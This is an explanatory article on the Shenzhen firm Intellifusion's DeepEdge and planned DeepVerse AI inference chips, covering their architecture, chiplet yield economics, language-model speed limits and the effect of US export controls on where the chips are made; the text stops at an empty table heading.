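# Intellifusion's DeepEdge AI chips and its domestic supply strategy under US export controls

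## What is Intellifusion, and which chips has it made?

Intellifusion (云天励飞) is a Shenzhen company that designs processors for running artificial intelligence models. It began in computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images, and built systems for city management and public transport. It sells two chip series, DeepEye and DeepEdge, and says Chinese suppliers handle every stage of their production. That claim draws attention because the United States put Intellifusion on its Entity List in June 2020, which means suppliers need a licence to send it controlled goods.

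Ning Chen, an engineer who had worked on both algorithms and chip architecture, founded Intellifusion and still runs it. Finet (2026), a Hong Kong financial news service, dates the founding to 2014. The shares began trading in April 2023 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. On the first day they rose as much as 189.2%, which valued the company at more than 40 billion yuan, according to *云天励飞*, a running list of headlines about the firm on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

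Intellifusion took its first chip to manufacture in 2018 and refocused on AI chips in July 2025. Press coverage reflected the change. DoNews called it an "edge AI" company in February 2025 (edge computing happens on or near the device that gathers the data), but by August described it as the first Chinese firm to commercialise a high-performance domestic inference chip. The company still has many other products and services, including study cameras for children, modules for earbuds and watches, traffic management systems and rented computing capacity. Of its 618 research and development staff, 102 have more than ten years' experience in chip design.

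The refocus coincided with an attempt to raise money in Hong Kong. Intellifusion first applied to list there on 30 July 2025 and submitted an updated application on 29 April 2026, according to 云天励飞's *关于申请发行境外上市外资股（H 股）并上市的进展公告* (2026), a progress notice to its Shanghai shareholders on the share issue. The first application had expired after six months, and Finet reports that the company did not get through its listing hearing in that time. On the same timetable, the second would have expired at the end of October 2026 unless the company cleared a hearing or renewed it. No record of a hearing, renewal or Hong Kong debut has been found, so the listing does not appear to have gone ahead.

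Intellifusion's *Application Proof*, its draft listing document of April 2026 (the "Hong Kong filing"), is the fullest public account of the company's chips. But Intellifusion wrote it to attract investors, and Hong Kong's stock exchange and securities regulator state on its cover that they take no responsibility for its accuracy.

### What a neural processing unit does

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. Each layer multiplies its input numbers, such as the brightness of the pixels in a picture, by stored numbers called weights and adds up the results. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, one output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and a layer may have thousands of such outputs. Engineers call one multiplication followed by one addition a multiply-accumulate, and a large model performs billions of them to produce a single word.

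Training finds the network's weights. The computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works backwards to see which weights contributed to the error, and adjusts each of them slightly. This takes enormous quantities of data, usually many processors at once, and fairly precise numbers, because the adjustments are small. Inference is the use of the trained model on a new picture or question. The weights stay fixed, the data passes through the network in one direction only, and rough numbers often suffice. Many models lose little accuracy when engineers round their weights to 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. Intellifusion says it will work only on inference and leave training to the large laboratories.

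Most of the AI industry does both jobs on graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips have thousands of small programmable cores, which engineers developed for drawing images and later found well suited to neural networks. A neural processing unit (NPU) is more specialized. Its designers give most of the silicon to grids of multiply-accumulate circuits and leave out hardware that neural networks do not need. Intellifusion's NPU combines scalar units for single numbers, vector units for lists of numbers, and tensor units for whole tables of numbers. For the work it suits, an NPU can be smaller and cheaper than a GPU and use less power, but it is less flexible. It may lack the instructions to run a new kind of network well, and developers who wrote their software for Nvidia's GPUs have to adapt it.

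Chip companies usually advertise the speed of NPUs in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. The figure is the number of multiply-accumulate circuits, times two (the multiplication and the addition count separately), times the clock speed. A chip with 8,192 such circuits running at one billion cycles per second would reach about 16 TOPS. This is a maximum, reached only when every circuit is working in every cycle. It also depends on the number format, because the same area of silicon can usually do more 8-bit operations than 16-bit ones. Intellifusion lists its designs as "8T" or "128T", without a format beside the figure.

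Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a model. For a language model with seven billion 8-bit weights, the chip performs roughly 14 billion operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word), which would take less than a thousandth of a second at 16 TOPS. But it must also read all seven gigabytes of weights. At 50 gigabytes per second, a plausible memory speed for a small device, that takes 0.14 seconds, about 160 times as long. A chip with twice the TOPS and the same memory would be hardly any faster at this task.

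### How a company without factories gets a chip made

Like Nvidia and most other chip designers, Intellifusion is "fabless", meaning it owns no chip factory and pays a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, to produce its designs. Its designers start with the algorithms they want to run, decide which instructions the processor needs, and lay out circuits to carry out those instructions. To shorten development time, Intellifusion plans to license processor, high-speed interface and multimedia technology from other firms. It also licenses its own NPU designs to customers who want to build them into their own chips.

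When the design is finished, the company sends the files to the foundry, a step known as tape-out. The foundry makes a set of masks, which work somewhat like photographic negatives, and uses them to print the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. Other contractors cut up the wafers, package the chips and test them. Tape-out is the milestone to look for in a chip company's announcements, because no physical chip exists to measure before then. It does not guarantee a product, since the first samples may have faults that force the designers to revise the layout and pay for new masks.

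The foundry's process node largely determines how good a given chip design can be. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres (28, 14, 7, 5). The names no longer correspond to the size of any part of the transistor, but a smaller number generally means more transistors fit in the same area and each uses less energy. Intellifusion says it made DeepEdge10, its main current chip, on a Chinese 14-nanometre process. Export controls restrict which foundries and nodes a company on the Entity List can use, so a designer in Intellifusion's position has to seek performance through architecture and packaging instead.

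### Five generations of Nova

Nova is Intellifusion's design for an NPU, the part of a chip that does neural network arithmetic. A finished chip also has general-purpose processor cores, memory connections and other circuits. The company counts five generations of Nova, each with its own version of the instruction set, the basic commands that the processor can execute.

| Design | Company's date | Instruction set | Range (TOPS) | Kinds of network |
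|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 100 | 2015–2017 | V1.0, inference | 0.5–8 | Convolutional |
| Nova 200 | 2018 | V2.0, inference | 1–16 | Adds recurrent |
| Nova 300 | 2020 | V2.1, inference | 2–32 | Adds LSTM |
| Nova 400 | 2022 | V3.0, inference with training support | 8–128 | Adds transformers |
| Nova 500 (planned) | 2025 | V4.0, inference with training support | 16–512 | Optimised for models with trillions of parameters |

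The last column follows the history of AI research, a few years behind. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image to pick out edges, shapes and eventually faces or vehicles, so they were the natural starting point for a company that analysed camera footage. Recurrent networks read a sequence such as speech one step at a time and carry a summary forward. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with extra controls over what it keeps and forgets, so Nova 300 was more a refinement than a new departure. Nova 400 took a larger step with transformers, which compare every element of a sequence with the others and underlie today's large language models. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, five years before the date Intellifusion gives for Nova 400.

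Intellifusion designed Nova so that a chip can contain one or more cores and several pieces of silicon can work together. The TOPS column lists 8 to 128 for Nova 400, which is exactly the range from the smallest DeepEdge10 chip to the largest. The upper figure therefore reflects how much silicon the company is prepared to combine, and is of little use for judging the efficiency of a single core. The planned rise to 512 TOPS could come from a better core, more cores, or both.

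Nova 500's date is also unclear. In its April 2026 filing, Intellifusion lists the chip under 2025 in the company chronology, but also calls it "upcoming" and says that only the fourth generation has completed research and development. Most likely, the 2025 date refers to the new instruction set and work on the hardware continues.

### DeepEye and DeepEdge

Intellifusion taped out its first chip, DeepEye1000, in 2018. It was a vision processor for cameras and other small devices. It could extract structured data from video, such as the presence of a person or a number plate, on the device itself, so the footage did not have to be sent over the network. The design is a compromise between a fixed-function chip, which is efficient but can run only what its designers foresaw, and a general-purpose processor. DeepEye1000 has its own instruction set for neural networks, so programmers can adapt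 it to later algorithms without a new chip.

Intellifusion announced DeepEdge10 in 2023. It combines the Nova 400 design with an eight-core general-purpose processor, and the standard version offers 16 TOPS. Nova 400 supports transformers, so the series can go beyond image recognition and run language models too. Intellifusion makes larger and smaller versions from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that work together in one package.

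Customers put these chips into smart cameras, service robots, inference servers and "edge boxes", which are small computers that process data near the sensors that collect it. On a city bus, for example, an onboard device counts passengers from camera footage at each stop and sends only the counts to a central server, which uses them to plan routes and dispatch vehicles.

### The unfinished chips: DeepVerse and DeepXBot

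DeepVerse is meant to take Intellifusion into data centres on the scale of the large cloud companies, which neither of these two series does. The company plans to sell it in accelerator cards, servers and clusters for running large models. In May 2026 it told investors that the chip would combine an NPU core with the programmability of a GPU, including support for moving software over from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. The chip would also have memory stacked on top of the processor to speed up access. *云天励飞：浦云天芯项目签约落地 将聚焦AI大算力推理芯片研发等*, in Securities Times (证券时报), reported these details and the news of a Shanghai subsidiary that is to work on large inference chips.

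Intellifusion gave more detail about the plan on 18 July 2026, when it presented a roadmap with three DeepVerse chips at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Each chip would handle a different part of running a language model. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, it generates the answer token by token and has to fetch its weights from memory repeatedly. When both phases share one chip, a long prompt can delay other users' answers. DeepVerse100P would therefore handle prefill, for prompts of up to about a million tokens, and DeepVerse100D would handle decode, with more memory bandwidth and faster links. DeepVerse100L would use the stacked memory and take over the feed-forward layers within decode, which are blocks of dense multiplication that make up much of a transformer.

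The technology site Zhidx (智东西) reported the roadmap in *WAIC重磅发布！云天励飞亮出芯片、万卡集群、软件栈完整算力版图* (2026), an enthusiastic article that also compares the planned system with Nvidia's. The comparison is inconsistent. One paragraph says DeepVerse would produce slightly fewer tokens per megawatt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the cheapest kind of service, because of its older manufacturing process, and would overtake them only in more demanding uses. The next says its overall performance has already surpassed Blackwell's. These claims can only be projections, as the word "expected" in one of the article's headings suggests, and they should carry little weight until someone can test a chip.

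It is unclear when that will be. 智东西 describes the roadmap as covering the next two years, while *云天励飞公布算力路线图 涵盖AI推理芯片和超节点异构集群* (2026), a report on the financial portal 东方财富网 (Eastmoney), puts it at a little over two, which would allow the last of the three chips to arrive in the second half of 2028. In the latest public update, Chen told a results meeting on 17 September 2026 that the chips in development were going well and that talks with potential customers were under way in parallel. His remarks, reported in 证券时报's *云天励飞：在研芯片进展顺利 和下游市场的对接在同步进行*, did not mention a tape-out or give a launch date, and no announcement of either has surfaced since.

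Intellifusion has shown one sign of preparing for manufacturing. Its operations used 112 million yuan more cash than they brought in during the first half of 2026, which DoNews attributes mainly to advance payments for wafer capacity. But the wafers could as easily be for more DeepEdge10 chips as for DeepVerse.

DeepXBot, the other unfinished series, is meant for humanoid robots and would speed up their perception, decision-making and control. Intellifusion already sells a "robotic brain" computing platform, but it runs on DeepEye1000 and DeepEdge10. The company has published much less about DeepXBot than about DeepVerse, and the July 2026 roadmap covered only data-centre chips.

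## How do the DeepEdge10 chips work?

All the DeepEdge10 chips share the same basic design. The standard version, which Intellifusion rates at 16 TOPS, is a small computer in a single package, with a Nova 400 NPU (also called NNP400T) and eight general-purpose processor cores.

A typical neural network layer uses the NPU's tensor, vector and scalar units. The tensor units multiply the inputs by the weights, which is most of the computation. The vector units then process whole lists of results, for example by setting every negative number to zero. The scalar units keep track of loop counters and memory addresses. Intellifusion describes the units as loosely coupled and pipelined, which should let the tensor units start on new data while the vector units finish the previous batch. Nova also has dedicated instructions for common steps in image recognition, where an ordinary processor would need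 many instructions.

The general-purpose cores run the operating system and control the device. At least some use RISC-V, an open instruction set with no licence fee. In November 2024 the company described the core as domestic, according to the financial news service Gelonghui. *Chinese chipmaker launches 14nm AI processor that's 90% cheaper than GPUs*, a 2024 Tom's Hardware report, lists a small graphics processor and "2+8" cores at 1.8 GHz, so the chip may have two cores beyond the eight in the filing.

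### Building bigger chips from one design

Intellifusion calls its method "AI Computation Blocks". Its designers lay out one standard computing unit and send that single design to the foundry, which prints many copies on each wafer. Each copy becomes a separate piece of silicon, called a die. A small chip has one die in its package, while a larger chip has several, connected by die-to-die (D2D) links so that they work as one.

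Chip-to-chip (C2C) links then join packages into larger systems. Intellifusion arranges these links as a "mesh torus". In a mesh, the chips form a grid and each one connects to its neighbours. A torus adds links from each edge of the grid to the opposite edge. In a four-by-four grid, these extra links cut the longest route from six steps to four.

The Hong Kong filing gives the TOPS of each product but not the number of dies, so the last column below is an inference that assumes the 16-TOPS chip contains one die.

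| Product | Peak TOPS | Dies (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEdge10C | 8 | 1, partly used |
| DeepEdge10 | 16 | 1 |
| DeepEdge10Max | 64 | 4 |
| DeepEdge200 | 128 | 8 |
| One accelerator card | up to 256 | 16 |

The DeepEdge10C could be a die with half of its NPU switched off, or one that runs at half speed. Chip companies often sell partly defective dies in this way. Alternatively, the basic die may provide 8 TOPS, in which case the DeepEdge10C contains one fully used die and the other figures in the column double.

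The card is the X6000, which contains the DeepEdge200, according to 云天励飞's *2024年年度报告* (2025), the company's annual report for 2024. Two DeepEdge200 chips would account for the card's 256 TOPS. Zhang (2025), in *Intellifusion Bets Big on Inference AI Chips as Demand Surges*, reports that the card can also decode 256 video streams at once, which would fit 16 identical dies, each decoding 16 streams. Zhang also puts the capacity of the company's largest server at 4 PFLOPS, or 4,000 trillion operations per second, about what 16 of these cards would provide. FLOPS normally refers to floating-point operations, but the match suggests that this figure counts 8-bit integer operations, as the card's does.

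### The DeepEye box

The DeepEdge10Max attracted attention abroad in 2024, when Intellifusion used it in the DeepEye box, a small computer priced at about 1,000 yuan ($140). Gelonghui's *Yun Tian Li Fei (688343.SH) has built a "Deep Eye" AI module* reported in June 2024 that the company was aiming the box at small and medium-sized businesses. Intellifusion marketed it with a slogan about AI hardware that was 90% cheaper and still covered 90% of uses.

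The basis for either percentage is unclear. A 90% saving implies an alternative that costs about 10,000 yuan, but Chen, the founder, compared the box with machines for training and running large models, which he said cost about a million yuan and do a very different job. Tom's Hardware more usefully compared the box's 48 TOPS with the minimum of 40 that Microsoft required for a laptop to count as an "AI PC". That put the box in the same class as a good laptop NPU, which is powerful enough to analyse video or run a small language model.

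That 48 TOPS figure conflicts with the filing, which gives 64 for the same chip. The plans announced in 2024 also included a 24-TOPS DeepEdge10Pro and a 96-TOPS DeepEdge10Ultra, but neither name appears in the company's later list of four chips. No published explanation has turned up, but a change in the performance of each die could explain the figures. At 12 TOPS per die, two, four and eight dies would give the planned 24, 48 and 96. At 16 TOPS per die, four and eight would give 64 and 128, the current figures for the 10Max and the DeepEdge200. Intellifusion may therefore have raised the clock speed by a third, or revised the die, and sold the planned Ultra as the DeepEdge200.

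Zuhair doubted at the time, in *Chinese AI Firm Unveils “DeepEye” AI Box, Featuring Up To 48 TOPS*, that the company would deliver the promised performance. The rise from 48 to 64 TOPS does not show whether it did, because both numbers are theoretical peaks.

### Why chiplets suit an older process

At 14 nanometres, transistors take up more room than on the newest processes, so a powerful chip needs a lot of silicon. Large dies are expensive because a single defect can ruin the whole piece. A simple model gives the yield, the share of dies that work, as

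yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a process leaves 0.2 defects per square centimetre and that a wafer has 640 square centimetres of usable area. A designer who needs eight square centimetres of silicon per chip could choose between these two approaches:

| | One large die | Eight small dies |
|---|---|---|
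| Area of each die | 8 cm² | 1 cm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 640 |
| Yield | 20% | 82% |
| Working dies | 16 | 524 |
| Complete chips | 16 | 65 |

The small dies yield four times as many chips from the same wafer. The gain depends on testing each die before packaging. If the contractor packaged untested dies in groups of eight, all eight would work in only 20% of the packages, the same as the share of large dies that work.

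A single tape-out also saves money. Each new design needs its own masks and months of checking, and a company with modest chip sales would struggle to recover that cost for four separate products. With the block method, Intellifusion pays for one design and can decide later how many dies to put in each package.

Losses during packaging reduce the gain. If each of a chip's eight dies had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, five of the 65 chips would fail. Identical dies also duplicate circuits that a larger chip may not need, such as processor cores, and a die sold on its own has D2D links it doesn't use.

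Performance suffers too, because sending data between dies takes longer and uses more energy than moving it within one. *A Scalable Multi-Chiplet Deep Learning Accelerator with Hub-Side 2.5D Heterogeneous Integration* (2023), a poster about another chiplet design, lists fast links, dense packaging and the division of work between dies as the main challenges. The Korean company Rebellions, whose REBEL-Quad accelerator joins four identical dies, advertises link speeds of up to one terabyte per second per channel, according to TechInsights' *Rebellions REBEL-Quad Champions a Chiplet-First Strategy for Large-Scale AI Inference*. Intellifusion's filing describes its links as fast but doesn't give their speed.

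Chiplets also do not make the transistors more efficient. Eight 14-nanometre dies may match the TOPS of one newer chip, but they will generally need more electricity and cooling. Intellifusion describes the series as "ultra-low power" but gives no figure in watts.

### Why TOPS does not predict the speed of a language model

Because a language model normally reads its weights again for every token, memory bandwidth sets an upper limit on its speed for a single user:

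tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

The limit assumes that the model produces one token at a time. Software that predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together can exceed this limit. In ordinary use, the speed is lower because the chip must also read the data it has stored about the conversation so far.

The filing and Zhang's report give the X6000's TOPS but not its memory bandwidth. Suppose the card can read 500 gigabytes per second. It could then generate at most 71 tokens per second for one user of a model with seven billion 8-bit weights, although its 256 TOPS would be enough for about 18,000. Storing the weights in four bits would double the limit to about 143.

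For comparison, Nvidia's H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second and its newer B200 reads 8, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The same formula puts their limits at about 480 and 1,140 tokens per second.

TOPS still matters when the model reads a prompt, because the chip can process many tokens each time it reads the weights. 环球网's *芯驰科技发布X10,AI座舱将迎来怎样翻天覆地的变化?*, a report on a Chinese car chip, gives realistic requirements. To run a seven-billion-weight model that starts answering a 512-token prompt within a second and then writes 20 tokens per second, a chip needs 30 to 40 TOPS and 90 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Writing at that speed takes only about 0.3 TOPS, while processing the prompt in one second takes at least 7, and more in practice because no chip keeps all its circuits busy.

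Serving many users at once also makes better use of the arithmetic units, since reading the weights once can produce a token for each user. The hypothetical card would need about 256 simultaneous users to keep those units fully busy. A data centre might have that many, but a robot or a camera usually has one.

Linking cards can also raise the limit for a single user, because the cards each read a share of the weights at the same time. But the cards must exchange partial results at every layer, so slow C2C links could cancel much of the benefit.

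### Stacking memory on the processor

Intellifusion plans to remedy this with what it calls a "near-memory hyper-converged architecture". Memory chips usually sit beside the processor, connected to it by a limited number of wires. In 3D hybrid bonding, the manufacturer places the memory directly on top of the processor and fuses tiny metal contacts on the two surfaces. The contacts are only micrometres apart, which leaves room for far more connections, and data travels a much shorter distance. The design also spreads small blocks of very fast memory among the computing units to hold data they will soon need again.

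Intellifusion claims bandwidth on the order of terabytes per second and delays under a nanosecond. The bandwidth is plausible for stacked memory. The delay figure can only apply to the connection, because this type of memory takes many nanoseconds to find and return data.

The filing describes this architecture as already developed, but also lists it among the breakthroughs the company still intends to pursue. None of the four DeepEdge10 chips appears to use it. Zhang reported that in July 2025 the company planned to launch it by late 2026 in a new generation of chips with ten times the bandwidth. That increase would raise the hypothetical card's limit from 71 tokens per second to 714. A year later, the company's roadmap assigned stacked memory to the DeepVerse100L, which has no announced launch date.

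Stacking has its own drawbacks. The processor heats the memory above it, so the memory loses data faster and needs refreshing more often. The area of the chip also limits how much memory fits on top, so a large model would still need many chips.

### Software and models

Developers usually write AI models in PyTorch, a free programming framework for many kinds of chip. Intellifusion's software has to translate each model into Nova instructions. It first converts the weights to a compact number format, then assigns each part of the work to a die or card. It can split layers between chips, put different layers on different chips, or run complete copies of the model side by side.

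IFIE, the developer's toolkit, works with vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for serving language models to many users. Below it, Hy3CAN controls the chip's computing, memory and communication. Compatibility with standard tools saves customers much of the work of rewriting their software, but Intellifusion's engineers may still need to make changes before a new type of model runs well.

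The company has announced support for a growing list of models:

- In 2024 it said the X5000, an earlier card built from DeepEdge10 dies, could run Meta's language model Llama 2 and its image model SAM, which outlines the objects in a picture.
- The X6000 followed, with support for Llama 3, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and several other models, according to 云天励飞's annual report.
- By July 2025 the DeepEdge10 platform also supported the DeepSeek R1 series and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, as 中国证券报 (2025) reported.

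"DeepSeek R1 series" is ambiguous because DeepSeek used the R1 name for both the full model, which has 671 billion weights, and much smaller models, some of which would fit on a single small device. The annual report says DeepEdge10 systems can run models of up to 671 billion weights, but the servers in the full R1 installation it describes use Huawei's Ascend chips.

A project in the city of Zhanjiang may provide better evidence. Intellifusion and its partners won the contract in March 2026 and plan to run DeepSeek and other Chinese models on Intellifusion's cards, according to 云天励飞's *关于2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026), a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange. The work was on schedule that July, but the reply gives no performance results.

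No independent benchmark of any DeepEdge10 chip has been found. The annual report says the X6000 is faster and cheaper to run "under the same conditions", but does not name the chip it was compared with. It also says a parking company recognised vehicles faster and more accurately after replacing its old chips with DeepEdge10, but gives no figures. By contrast, SemiAnalysis tests Nvidia's main data-centre chips every day on serving software that Intellifusion also supports. A comparable test of the X6000 would need to report tokens per second and power use on a named model, along with number format, prompt length and number of users.

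## How have US export controls affected the chips and their manufacture?

US export controls restrict both what anyone may supply to Intellifusion and the machines that Chinese foundries need to make its chips. Since October 2022, the supply restrictions have effectively closed foreign foundries to the company. The dates and the economics of small chips suggest that sanctions are only part of the reason Intellifusion uses a Chinese 14-nanometre process.

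### The Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, put Intellifusion on the Entity List on 5 June 2020. The company was one of nine Chinese organisations that BIS listed over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. BIS accused Intellifusion and six of the others of enabling high-technology surveillance there.

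Intellifusion calls its involvement "alleged" and says it does not develop or market its systems "for exclusive use" in mass surveillance. That denial is narrow, because most surveillance technology has other uses too. Its second-largest customer in 2023, a telecoms company, paid 42 million yuan for a facial recognition system, though nothing connects that sale with Xinjiang.

The listing's licence requirement covers anything "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), which includes all US-made goods, software and technology, wherever they are. Even a Chinese distributor needs a licence to sell Intellifusion an American processor it already has in stock. BIS applies a presumption of refusal to most items and considers the rest case by case. The most serious loss for a chip designer is probably design software, which American companies dominate.

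In 2020, goods made outside the US generally needed a licence only if controlled US content made up more than 25% of their value. A chip that Intellifusion had designed itself and ordered from a factory in Taiwan would normally have stayed within that limit, so the listing alone did not force the company to manufacture in China.

The surveillance allegation may also limit who can fund the chips. Intellifusion's lawyers think a separate US rule on outbound investment could bar American investors from buying shares in the Hong Kong offering, though they could still buy shares later on the open market.

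### Footnote 4 and foreign foundries

On 7 October 2022 BIS added Footnote 4 to Intellifusion's entry. The footnote brings in a "foreign direct product rule", which lets BIS control goods made abroad with US technology even if they contain nothing American. An item needs a licence if it meets both of these conditions:

- The item is a direct product of certain US software or technology, or comes from a factory whose essential equipment is.
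- The supplier knows that a Footnote 4 company is a party to the sale, or that the item will go into something such a company makes, buys or orders.

Nearly every advanced foundry uses American machines to deposit, etch or inspect the layers of a chip, so its products meet the first condition. Any order from Intellifusion meets the second. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea therefore need a licence to make Intellifusion's chips at any process node, whether the order is for a simple 28-nanometre camera chip or a 5-nanometre one.

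Read literally, the rule also applies to Chinese foundries, since it covers factories anywhere outside the United States and deliveries within China. If the foundry that makes DeepEdge10 uses American machines, as Chinese 14-nanometre lines generally do, it would need a licence to deliver the wafers. Intellifusion's lawyers do not address this point directly. They argue that its chip development falls outside the regulations because its dealings with "certain customers" do not trigger the rule, but the foundry is a supplier, not a customer. In practice, BIS can do little about a sale between two Chinese companies except further restrict the foundry's access to equipment.

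### Controls on Chinese foundries

BIS released the main equipment controls on the same day as Footnote 4. They require a licence to supply Chinese factories that make logic chips that are at 16/14 nanometres or below, or that use "non-planar" transistors. In these, current flows through a raised fin of silicon, the usual design at 14 nanometres. BIS also barred Americans from helping such factories without a licence, which matters because toolmakers' engineers often install and maintain the machines.

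In December 2024 BIS added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool to the controls, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China*. BIS also put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.

DeepEdge10 is at the 16/14-nanometre threshold set by the US export controls. A foundry that already had a 14-nanometre line in 2022 could keep running it, but expanding the line or replacing worn-out American machines became harder. Foundries can use much of the same equipment to make 7-nanometre chips, so Intellifusion may have to compete for capacity with much larger chip designers such as Huawei.

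Intellifusion reports no material supply disruption that it attributes to its listing. It says it will work closely with domestic suppliers to secure capacity and keep adapting its designs to Chinese processes to improve performance and yield. Any indirect harm from the equipment controls would show up in wafer prices, yields and waiting times, none of which the company publishes.

Other rules limit how far an unlisted subsidiary could get around the controls by ordering chips for its own products from a foreign foundry. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below is an advanced data-centre chip, which needs a licence for export to China. They can overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the designer or a trusted packaging company certifies that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

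On 19 November 2026, BIS narrowed these options for designers it has not approved, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The new limits depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a subsidiary with a parent in Shenzhen would probably gain little by registering abroad.

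### Who makes DeepEdge10?

Intellifusion says it achieved full domestic production in 2020, with Chinese partners for wafers, packaging, testing and substrates (the bases on which chips are mounted). This most likely refers to DeepEye1000, because the company did not announce DeepEdge10 until 2023. Zhang reported that the company claimed to be the first to mass-produce chips like DeepEdge10 with entirely domestic fabrication and packaging.

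"Domestic" means only that these stages take place in China. The foundry's machines may be foreign, and Intellifusion does not say whose design software it uses or which firms license technology to it.

SMIC, China's largest foundry, is the obvious candidate to manufacture the chips because it was the first Chinese foundry to begin volume production at 14 nanometres, in 2019. This is an inference from SMIC's capabilities, and its Shanghai rival Hua Hong has also worked on a 14-nanometre process. Neither Intellifusion's filing, which describes its manufacturing partners, nor Tom's Hardware's report on the DeepEye box names a foundry. No known public record confirms that SMIC makes the chips.

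Intellifusion's five largest suppliers in each year from 2023 to 2025 sold it servers, Bluetooth chips, microphone modules and similar goods, and none is described as a foundry. But a foundry could easily have been too small a supplier to rank among them. The fifth-largest supplier received between 28 and 46 million yuan a year, while the chips and related products that Intellifusion sold to business customers in 2025 cost it only about 13.5 million yuan.

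A sanctions check by Intellifusion's lawyers is weak evidence that SMIC is not a direct supplier. SMIC has been on the Entity List since December 2020 and on a US Treasury list of companies with alleged military or surveillance ties since 2021. The lawyers screened Intellifusion's suppliers and customers and reported only one supplier on the Treasury list. They described the dealings with it as mainly smart-city software and video analytics, which does not sound like a foundry's business. The company also says that none of its "material counterparties" is on an international sanctions list.

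If SMIC had sold wafers directly to Intellifusion, the check should have found it. SMIC could still be making the chips if Intellifusion buys wafers through an intermediary, as small designers often do, or orders from an SMIC subsidiary that the Treasury list does not name.

### Did sanctions shape the design?

Intellifusion says it achieved full domestic production in the same year that BIS added it to the Entity List, which gives some support to the idea that US export controls affected its chips and their manufacture. It also describes its chiplet architecture as a way to expand computing power "within domestic fabrication constraints", which come partly from the US equipment controls. The choice of RISC-V is consistent with such an effect, because US export controls do not apply to a published instruction set.

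Intellifusion probably chose a Chinese process for DeepEdge10 before US rules left it no alternative. In 2020, foreign foundries could still generally make its chips. Footnote 4 ended that more than two years later, and the company announced DeepEdge10 the following year. But a chip of this kind takes years to develop, and designers usually choose a foundry early because they must fit the layout to its process. Intellifusion may have expected stricter rules, since the US had already used a similar rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

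Intellifusion also had good commercial reasons to manufacture in China. The government had been subsidising domestic chipmaking since well before the listing, including through a national investment fund set up in 2014. The company cites predictable costs, a faster response to urgent orders and stable deliveries. Domestic production also helps it pursue large Chinese customers that are looking for a second supplier.

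A small edge chip might use a 14-nanometre process even without export controls, because masks and design work cost far more at the newest nodes. Nvidia was free to use any foundry when it built Xavier, its 2018 chip for robots and vehicles, on a 12-nanometre TSMC process. Xavier delivers about 30 TOPS, in the same range as the smaller DeepEdge10 chips. Companies can also have reasons to use chiplets that are unrelated to sanctions. AMD built its first EPYC server processors from four identical 14-nanometre dies in 2017, mainly to save money.

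The comparison looks worse for Intellifusion at the top of its range. By 2022 Nvidia had moved to an 8-nanometre process for Xavier's successor, Orin, while the 128-TOPS DeepEdge200 still uses 14-nanometre dies. In a data centre, where electricity and cooling are major costs, a designer free to choose would almost certainly pick a newer process. So sanctions probably had little effect on the performance of the camera and robot chips, but they are a serious handicap for the DeepEdge200 and the planned DeepVerse series.

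The controls also create demand for Chinese chips. The November 2026 rules require a licence for advanced chips that a supplier knows will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure of computing power. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it. Chinese companies that can no longer rent as much computing power abroad may buy more Chinese chips, though Huawei and other large suppliers are better placed than Intellifusion to benefit.

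### Does an older node "sidestep" the sanctions?

Footnote 4 applies to Intellifusion at every node, so TSMC would need a licence to make the 14-nanometre chip in the company's DeepEye box. The equipment controls also cover 14-nanometre production. To fall outside them, a foundry would have to use an older process, such as 28 nanometres with conventional flat transistors. The 2024 Tom's Hardware headline about the box, which claimed that the chip's "older node sidesteps US sanctions", is therefore misleading.

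There is a third type of control, on the performance of finished chips, and here the headline is closer to the truth. BIS calculates total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = TOPS × number of bits in each operation

Since October 2023, exporting a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China has required a US licence. Lower thresholds, starting at 1,600, apply to chips with high performance for their area. The figures below assume that Intellifusion's TOPS refer to 8-bit operations.

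| Chip | TOPS (8-bit) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEdge10 | 16 | 128 |
| DeepEdge10Max | 64 | 512 |
| DeepEdge200 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 |

All the DeepEdge10 chips fall below the US export-control thresholds. But these thresholds limit what foreign companies can sell to China, and Intellifusion would be free to exceed them with a chip made in China. In practice, the company avoids the restrictions because it manufactures there. Using the older 14-nanometre node helps only indirectly, because Chinese foundries can make these chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which they cannot buy.

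### Subsidiaries and their US purchases

BIS listed Intellifusion but none of its subsidiaries. Under BIS guidance, the restrictions did not extend to legally separate companies merely because a listed company owned them. A subsidiary could therefore buy American hardware if the item did not need a licence for China generally and the listed parent was not a party to the deal.

Intellifusion says some of its subsidiaries did so between 2023 and 2025. This is hard to square with other statements in the same filing:

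| Subject | What Intellifusion or its lawyers say |
|---|---|
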